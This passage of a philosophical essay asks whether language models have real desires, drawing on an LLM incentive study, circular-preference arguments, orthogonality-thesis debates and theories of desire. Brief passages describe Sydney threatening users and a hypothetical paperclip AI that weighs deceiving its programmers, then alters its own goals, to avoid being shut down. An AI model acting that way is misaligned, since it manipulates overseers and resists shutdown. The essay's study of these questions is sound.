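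Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models will work for what they say they prefer. They first repeated the ranking procedure with seven models, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. They used some of each model's choices to fit a number to each outcome, with a larger gap between two numbers meaning that the model was more likely to choose the higher-numbered outcome. On average, these numbers correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices.

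Then they had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the prizes, judged which piece was better. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 of these comparisons.

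The quality of the models' work did not reliably differ when outcomes they ranked highly were at stake, in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. One might expect better work if the models wanted those outcomes. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
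|---|---|---|
| A favoured outcome instead of a disfavoured one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An appeal to make a great effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Telling the models to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Offering a harmful prize made it worse overall, even after the researchers excluded cases where a model refused to write anything. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that the outcomes matter to a model in other contexts.

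One reader of the results suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes offered in the same sort of prompt did change the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is weaker than the second, because one of the harmful prizes was bioweapons research, and training may have taught models to avoid bioweapons wherever the word appears, even in a scenario they don't believe.

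Another reader asked whether the models were already doing as well as they could, in which case no prize would help. That may be true of some tasks. Ackerman says the study used writing because a strong appeal for effort brought no improvement on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. But the models had room to improve on the writing tasks, because the appeals for effort and the "world-class" prompts did improve their work. Offering prizes the models favoured produced no better writing than a competition with no prize, even when the prize was saving a thousand human lives.

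We should still be careful about inferring that the models have no desires. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, and a professional translator might translate no better for a charity she loved than for one she found dull, even though her preference would show in where she sent her own money. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of the paper, models' preferences showed in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

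Other researchers reported in 2026 that models' stated motivation for different tasks agrees with the tasks they choose. Ackerman thinks his study tested something different, because a model's stated liking for a task may be a prediction that it will do the task well. His study kept the task the same and changed only what would follow from success.

The results also fit a model whose main goal is to do what the prompt asks. Such a model responds to an appeal for more effort because the appeal is a request for better work. A prize changes what will happen afterwards but isn't a request for better work, so the model's effort stays the same. The preferences the researchers measured may then be real but have no effect on effort, which depends on what the prompt asks. This doesn't explain why the models wrote worse when the prizes were harmful, since nobody asked them to. Ackerman also reports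 that when the gap between two outcomes was at its largest, the favoured one won slightly more often. This came entirely from policies, and seemed to happen because the models did worse work for the policies they liked least. If these results hold up, what models are averse to affects their work more than what they favour.

### Can something with circular preferences want anything?

Goldstein argues that the way language models choose words should make their preferences incoherent. Suppose a model has to choose between jobs, two at a time, and is uncertain how the person in the text would rank them. It spreads its probability over four rankings:

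| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Poetry, chess, coding | 0.4 |
| Chess, coding, poetry | 0.2 |
| Coding, poetry, chess | 0.2 |
| Coding, chess, poetry | 0.2 |

Poetry comes above chess in the first and third rankings, which have a combined probability of 0.6, so a model that always gives the likeliest answer will choose poetry over chess. It will also choose chess over coding, because chess ranks above coding with a probability of 0.6. But coding comes above poetry in the last three rankings, which again add up to 0.6, so it will choose coding over poetry. The three choices therefore form a cycle, even though each is the likeliest answer. If the model were willing to pay a little for each swap, someone could take it from chess to poetry, from poetry to coding, and from coding back to chess, leaving it with less money and nothing gained.

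If the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, even two rankings are enough to produce circular preferences. Goldstein assumes that the probabilities reflect what the sentences mean, so that the model's answers about poetry and chess draw on the same rankings as its answers about chess and coding. A model could avoid circular preferences by being inconsistent in this way or by becoming certain of one ranking. He thinks training for accurate prediction works against both.

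Many philosophers think that an agent's behaviour has to be fairly consistent for it to have desires. Goldstein accepts that it needn't be perfectly consistent, since people's preferences may sometimes be circular too. But he argues that we can explain most of what a person does by her beliefs and desires, and treat the lapses as noise or as the effect of some particular bias. For a language model, he thinks we already have a better explanation, which is that it simply follows the probabilities of words.

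Zhou and Ackerman's study weakens this argument. Their seven models passed checks for circular preferences, and a single ranking predicted most of each model's choices on a subject. The choices may have been easier than those in Goldstein's example, and he leaves open how often real models behave incoherently. But he preferred the explanation in terms of word probabilities because it predicts circular preferences where an explanation in terms of desires doesn't. If circular preferences are rare in practice, that reason is much weaker.

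In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject a cruder version of the same thought, the common inference that a language model doesn't understand or want anything because it is "just" predicting the next word. They reply that a banknote is dyed linen and cotton, but nobody concludes that it is only that and so has no value. As with the salted crisps and the thirst, a model's word probabilities can explain its answer without ruling out an explanation in terms of what it wants.

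They themselves think language models have beliefs and desires much as people do. ChatGPT answers questions, which they regard as a kind of action guided by beliefs. If beliefs and desires together produce action, a system with actions and beliefs should have desires too. They attribute ChatGPT's aims to training, in which network settings that score well persist into the next round while others fade, much as in natural selection. In their view, ChatGPT aims at truth because its training text came largely from people who were trying to say true things.

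The account of training makes it plausible that a model has some aims that did not come from a prompt, but it is harder to say which ones. Training might have selected for telling the truth, sounding like the people who wrote the training text, or pleasing the people who rated the answers. These usually go together, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun, but they would conflict when a false answer would please the raters.

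People who think desire depends on pleasure will object that language models feel none. Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of Josh, who wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it. They also suggest that pleasure may matter to desire because it motivates, and that something else could motivate a machine. Finally, they argue that if desire does require pleasure, then language models must feel pleasure, because they have desires. This argument is valid, but it will convince only people who are already more confident that ChatGPT wants things than that it feels nothing.

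Goldstein's second argument is about what goes on inside a model. In a person, beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others. In a language model, he says, the internal states determine how likely each word is, and desire plays no part. He admits that a model might still have developed something like desires deep in its network that shape these probabilities. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a search for such states in Gemma-3-27B, using probes to read the network's activity and edits to change it. The researchers looked for states that encode how much the model wants a task and also help drive its choice. As with the courier, a representation with no influence on behaviour would not be a desire.

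### The model and the conversation

Goldstein's circular preferences arise when someone asks the model each question in a separate conversation. If all the questions come in one conversation, the model's earlier choices of poetry over chess and chess over coding are in its context, so it can consistently choose poetry over coding. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to keep the same desires across every conversation, from the agent of the context, which exists in only one. His argument is a problem for the agent of the model, but it allows that an agent of the context may exist.

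Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see everything the model does as aimed at one goal. One answer they consider is that every session produces a different agent. An agent playing chess in one session would want to win and have no interest in the poem that another agent wrote in an earlier session. Another answer is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains both the chess and the poem. They find the evidence inconclusive, but they think the question will become easier to settle for those who care about inner states, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

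If each session has its own agent, a new prompt in a new session doesn't change what any agent wants. The agent that played chess no longer exists, and the one that writes a poem never wanted to win. The courier's case is more like a chess game that a user interrupts to ask for a poem, because the goal changes within a single conversation, which still contains the moves. Models usually comply without protest, so whatever wanted to win the game seems not to mind losing that desire.

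Whether a model would mind having a conversation ended may depend on which agent has the desires. Goldstein points out that if they belonged to the underlying model, it would have little reason to resist, because the next conversation would involve the same desires. An agent that existed only in the conversation would have more to lose. He mentions Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine in 2023, which began to threaten users as conversations grew longer. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Goldstein suggests that long conversations may give a model's preferences time to settle, although the preferences Sydney seems to have settled on were undesirable.

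Sydney also shows that the character a company gives its model may not last through one long conversation, let alone a deliberate attempt to change it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argued in 2025 that current training methods produce only shallow dispositions, which depend heavily on the prompt, and that trained models don't really weigh one norm against another. Murray Shanahan and his colleagues similarly describe a chatbot as playing whatever role the conversation suggests. If they are right, a model's honesty or kindness also depends partly on the prompt, and someone can change it with the right words.

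But some of what training instils carries over from one prompt to another. Chatbots refuse certain requests across a wide range of conversations. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, harmful prizes lowered the quality of the work in all four kinds of writing, though the difference was clear only for grant summaries and translations. Suppose the courier robot slows down for pedestrians whether its dial points to "deliver" or "recycle". The dial then sets where it goes, but not whether it cares about running people over. A language model could likewise have some wants that the prompt sets and others that hold under almost every prompt. Researchers can measure how many of these stable wants models have, and how much pressure they would survive, by changing the prompt and seeing what stays the same.

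## Does the argument cover every possible change of desire?

The courier robot's dial has only two settings, "deliver" and "recycle", and the two jobs are much alike. Both involve carrying parcels through the same streets, and the robot already understands what an address and a recycling plant are. Even if it has genuine goals at both settings, it might not have one at a third, such as "lower interest rates". Someone who thinks that what is true of this dial is true of any change of desire can argue like this:

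1. Turning the dial from "deliver" to "recycle" leaves the robot's competence intact, and the robot genuinely wants whatever the dial selects.
2. For any want at all, a dial could have a setting that produces it.
3. So any agent could come to have any want, genuinely and without becoming less competent.

On several theories of desire, the claim about the two settings holds only if the engineers have connected the dial to the right parts of the robot, such as the part that learns. Even if they have, it isn't obvious that the claim extends to every setting, and the conclusion could mean at least three things.

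### Three conclusions

The claim that an agent can have any goal could mean that for every goal, some possible agent has it. It could also mean that one particular agent could have any goal, or that every change of goal would be equally easy. The first reading doesn't imply either of the others.

Armstrong argues that an agent could have almost any goal. Someone who denies this of a particular goal, he says, must believe that a society that badly wanted to build a capable agent with that goal would be bound to fail, even with a million years and huge resources, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. This is persuasive for most goals, but the society would be building a new agent rather than changing an existing one, so its success wouldn't show that the courier could have the same goal.

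Armstrong comes closer to changing an existing agent when he imagines engineers changing the goals of a human-like AI system. They start with a utilitarian charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries, but doesn't meet the people she saves or want to. They then replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He admits that this is speculative, and his example makes the change easy because her work already consists of finding the plan that produces the biggest number. A nurse would be harder to convert, because her desire to help her patients is bound up with affection for them and with many habits of noticing how they are.

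Armstrong also describes a way to make a program pursue any goal towards which a machine can measure progress. One part of the program wants above all to survive, and another part erases it unless it makes progress towards the goal. The program as a whole then pursues the goal, although the threatened part wants it only as a means of staying alive. Armstrong thinks that if this part were anything like a human being, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors.

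Some changes of desire are harder to make than others. Bostrom says that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and that it might still be hard to give a superintelligent agent a goal of your choice even if you knew how to build the intelligence. He expects a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to instill than human-like values. Some methods would also make the agent less competent. Armstrong suggests, for example, putting random errors into a program to see what new goals emerge. This would probably make the program less intelligent, and restoring its intelligence would probably undo part of the change.

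People can move from one of these conclusions to another without noticing. According to the post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the claim that any goal could go with any level of intelligence gets confused with the much bolder claim that we should expect almost no relationship between the two. Similarly, a dial could in principle have a certain setting without anyone knowing how to make such a dial.

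### Human wants can change from outside too

The courier's goals aren't fake merely because somebody could change them. Enough neuroscience could presumably change human goals too. Researchers can already make mice eat by shining light on the right neurons, and Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash seems to have come and gone as his brain stimulator was switched on and off. If being changeable were enough to make a goal fake, no human being would have a genuine goal, but people do have genuine goals.

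This parity argument requires much less than the argument about dials with every setting. It requires only that each human want could be changed or removed, not that people could be given every conceivable want, so it would still hold even if many wants were impossible to install.

A sceptic could accept that human beings have no genuine goals either. But our question was whether the courier has goals in the way that a thirsty person has the goal of getting a drink. If neither has any, the dial still doesn't make the courier different from the person in this respect.

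A more promising reply is that human wants are much harder to change in practice. Any passer-by can turn the courier into a recycler, but no surgeon knows how to make a father stop caring about his children. Perhaps a want is genuine only if it is hard enough to change.

Differences of degree can be important, but how hard it is to change a desire depends partly on things that have nothing to do with the agent's mind. Suppose the owner bolts a steel plate over the dial that would take a year to cut through. The robot's desire to deliver parcels may now be harder to change than some people's desires, but the plate hasn't made it any more real. Or suppose a laboratory invents a cheap headset that can alter any human desire, and locks it in a cupboard. Human desires are now easy to change, but a woman who was thirsty just before the invention still wants water.

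Human wants also vary widely in how easily they change. The smell of a bakery can make you want bread within seconds, while thirty years of defeats may not stop a man supporting his football team. The desire for bread is just as real as his loyalty, though weaker and briefer.

A better reason to care how hard wants are to change is that a person's wants often resist change because they are connected to her memories, her habits and each other. The courier may have few such connections. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that our talk of reasons emerges from rich, stable patterns of desire. He doubts that a creature whose only desire is to keep eating plankton would ever form the concept of a reason, but he doesn't deny that it wants the plankton. So having few connections may limit what sort of agent the courier is without showing that its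 one want is fake. A rich pattern of wants could also be easy to change, for example in a robot with a dial that replaced the whole pattern at a touch.

### Concepts, beliefs and other wants

An agent can't want something it has no concept of. If the owner turned the dial to "lower interest rates" and the robot had no representation of interest rates, it wouldn't know what to do or even what it was failing to do.

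Engineers could install the concept along with the desire, but they would then be changing what the robot understands as well as what it wants. In some cases they wouldn't need to install the concept. A medieval farmer with a fever couldn't want penicillin under that name, but he could want whatever would cure him, and penicillin might have satisfied that desire.

A goal may also be too complicated for an agent to cope with. Armstrong sets aside any goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that the agent would need twenty years to look up each time it checked what it wanted. A goal that nobody could achieve is less of a problem. His example is disproving modus ponens, the rule that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. An intelligent agent would soon realise that this meant proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried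 to do.

What an agent learns can make it unclear what its goal was. Geraschenko (2016), in a comment on Arbital's entry about the orthogonality thesis, asks whether a very powerful agent could have the goal of maximising phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. The agent could presumably want this before it studied chemistry. Afterwards it might still want something that doesn't exist, or pursue the nearest real thing instead. He wonders whether even a paperclip maximiser might interpret "paperclip" more loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

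Other desires depend on beliefs. Suppose a dial made a woman want to harm her dentist but left her beliefs unchanged, including her belief that he had never done anything wrong. She might want him to suffer, but she couldn't want revenge, because revenge is a response to a perceived wrong. To give her that desire, the dial would also have to make her believe that he had wronged her, and perhaps give her a memory of it.

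An instrumental want is also difficult to change by itself. If a technician deleted only the robot courier's desire to reach the bridge, the desire would return the next time the robot planned its route to Mill Lane. To remove it permanently, she would have to change the destination or the map.

Lenman describes an ordinary radio listener whose desire is connected to many more of his beliefs and other desires. The man turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music. He wants to do things that will bring him pleasure later, since he may come to regret a life without it. He also knows that people don't much like those who never have fun, and he wants to be liked. Giving a second man the same desire for the same reasons would require giving him much of the first man's outlook too.

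This means that a dial can't always swap one want for another without changing something else in the agent, though it doesn't prove that there are wants no dial could produce.

### Circular preferences

The courier could be set to prefer having the parcels at Mill Lane to having them at the recycling plant, the plant to the harbour, and the harbour to Mill Lane. Wherever it took them, it would rather they were somewhere else, so it would drive round the city until its battery ran out. If one of the three places closed, it would go to whichever of the other two it preferred and stay there. But while all three are open, it isn't steering towards any final location for the parcels, so it seems to have preferences but no goal about where the parcels should end up.

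Armstrong's rough test for having a goal is whether an agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. This robot ends every day with a flat battery, wherever it starts. But it isn't looking for ways to flatten its battery, and it would stop driving if somebody blocked the road to the harbour and left it at Mill Lane.

Circular preferences also expose a weakness in one argument for the orthogonality thesis. The argument is that there are so many possible minds that, for any goal, at least one of them must have it. Geraschenko points out that the same reasoning would show that some powerful agent has circular preferences, which defenders of the thesis tend to deny. He compares it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers. A theorem rules that out, and he thinks there may also be theorems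 showing that very capable minds can't have certain goals.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the size of the space of minds was only ever a crude first argument, useful against people who assume that every AI system must want the same thing. He thinks the better arguments for the thesis don't support circular preferences, and that its defenders can exclude them without losing anything they need. That seems right for a goal like making paperclips. But he thereby concedes that the number of possible minds can't show that a dial could have a setting for every want. Geraschenko adds that the claim becomes trivial if "any goal" means only any goal that a capable agent can have.

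### Goals that interfere with competence

An owner might turn the dial to "be bad at planning". The robot would then use its planning skill to damage its planner, and might soon be unable to find the depot. Armstrong also mentions indirect versions, such as wanting to impress people who want you to be less efficient. He thinks it is hard to see how an agent with a goal like this could have become intelligent. This is less puzzling for a switchable agent, which can become intelligent with one goal before somebody gives it another.

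*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent's surroundings may also limit which goals it keeps. In its example, a machine cares only about paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of turning it off. The machine considers pretending to care about the programmers, but expects they would probably catch it. Instead, it changes its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it calculates that it will make more paperclips this way than if they turn it off.

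Miller and colleagues argue that the machine may do better by changing its goal than by keeping the old one and behaving considerately, because other agents may respond to the goal itself if they can partly observe it. The courier's dial, for example, is on its back, where everyone can read it. If other robots at the depot refused to share their charging points with a recycler, a clever courier might turn its own dial to "recycle half" so that it could recycle anything at all. A less clever courier might not think of this, and would keep its goal.

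They use the term "strong orthogonality thesis" for the claim that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment, and these cases are counterexamples to it. They think agents that start with different goals might end up with nearly the same one in a fiercely competitive environment. They don't dispute the weak thesis, that for more or less any combination of goal and intelligence, there is some environment where they are compatible. For example, an agent far more powerful than everyone around it could keep even a very unpopular goal. So the owner may be able to give the courier a goal that the courier will have good reason to abandon by the end of the week.

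### Saucers of mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considered someone who claims to want a saucer of mud. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she held that we can make sense of this only if we know in what respect the mud seems good to him. He may be wrong about the mud, but what he thinks he sees in it must really be a kind of good. If he believes that mud cures warts, for example, the good he sees in it is health, which is a real good even if the mud does nothing for him. If he says that he just wants the mud and that nothing about it seems good, Anscombe thinks his use of the word "want" no longer makes sense. If she is right, no dial could make someone want a saucer of mud without seeing anything good in it.

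Lenman thinks the puzzle comes largely from naming an object instead of the state of affairs that the person wants. "I want a fish" is clear in a restaurant or on a river bank because we know what people do with fish there. We don't know what anyone does with a saucer of mud, so "I want a saucer of mud" confuses us. But if someone says he wants a saucer of mud brought to him and placed in his hands, we know exactly what would satisfy him. We may find his desire baffling, as we would a passenger's request for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane, but we think him odd because we understand what he wants.

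The engineers could label a setting "put a saucer of mud in the owner's hands", and anyone could tell whether the robot was trying to do it. This seems a good answer to the objection that the desire is nonsense.

Quinn's man who turns on radios for no reason raises a different difficulty, because his aim is clear. In a passage that Smithies and Weiss quote in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Quinn objects that the man's disposition to turn on radios gives him no reason to do so, even if he would lose nothing by it. The disposition may help explain what he does, but it "does not make the act sensible".

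Smithies and Weiss agree that the man has no reason to turn on radios. They think a desire always gives its owner at least some reason to act, so they infer that he doesn't want to turn on radios at all. Someone who thinks desires are dispositions to act can reply that he has a desire but no reason to act on it, in which case we learn more about reasons than about desires from the example.

Even if Smithies and Weiss are right about the man who turns on radios, the strangeness of his goal isn't the problem. They think that the man in the philosopher Donald Davidson's example, who has a yen to drink a can of paint, has a reason to drink it, although he has a much stronger reason not to, since it would make him very sick. So they could accept that Radiowoman, whose chip makes her feel drawn to playing radios, has a real desire. Quinn thought a feeling wasn't enough and that the man would also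 need to believe that turning on radios led to something good or away from something bad. A device that changed his desires would then have to change his opinions too. These views restrict how such a device must work more than what it can make somebody want.

### Replacing every want at once

If a dial has to change many other things along with a want, less of the original agent remains. Suppose a dial replaces all of a reflective courier's wants at once, and also its views about which wants are good, but leaves its skills and memories alone. The courier may not be the same agent after somebody turns the dial.

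If an agent is simply a certain body or machine, it is clearly the same agent after its desires change. On psychological theories of identity, which go back to John Locke, whether it is the same agent depends on how much of its mental life continues. The courier still remembers yesterday's round and knows the same streets, so a good deal continues. Derek Parfit thought that this kind of psychological connection is what matters in survival, and that it comes in degrees.

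Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might swap bodies, memories and skills so freely that it would sometimes be more useful to tell them apart by their final values. Turning the dial would then replace one agent with another, so by definition the courier could not have a different final goal. But this is a decision about how to count agents, and it doesn't suit people very well. A man who loses his faith at forty and comes to care about quite different things is still the same person.

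The machine in Miller and colleagues' story has something to lose on either view. After it has come to care about people, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that would turn it back into a paperclip maximiser. It uses a lot of computing power to look for one, and briefly considers destroying itself to prevent the change. It regards its old goal as a disaster and fears having that goal again.

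On most theories of desire, there are goals after the dial turns whether or not the courier is still the same agent. The courier that leaves the depot the next morning and looks for a way round the roadworks to the recycling plant is either the old one with newly acquired goals or a new one that has had these goals for as long as it has existed. The exception is a theory such as Dretske's, on which an agent's goals depend on what its own learning has shaped its states to do. A new courier might not count as having done the old one's training, and it would then begin with no goals, like the copy that lightning assembled in a scrapyard.

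Identity matters more to the question of whose goals they are. If the courier survives the change, somebody has overwritten its values, and it has the same complaint as Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed. If it doesn't survive, nobody has overwritten the new courier's values, and the only agent with a complaint no longer exists. Suppose the old courier had promised a customer that her parcel would arrive by noon. The robot now carrying the parcel to the plant remembers making that promise, but it is breaking its own word only if it is the same agent.
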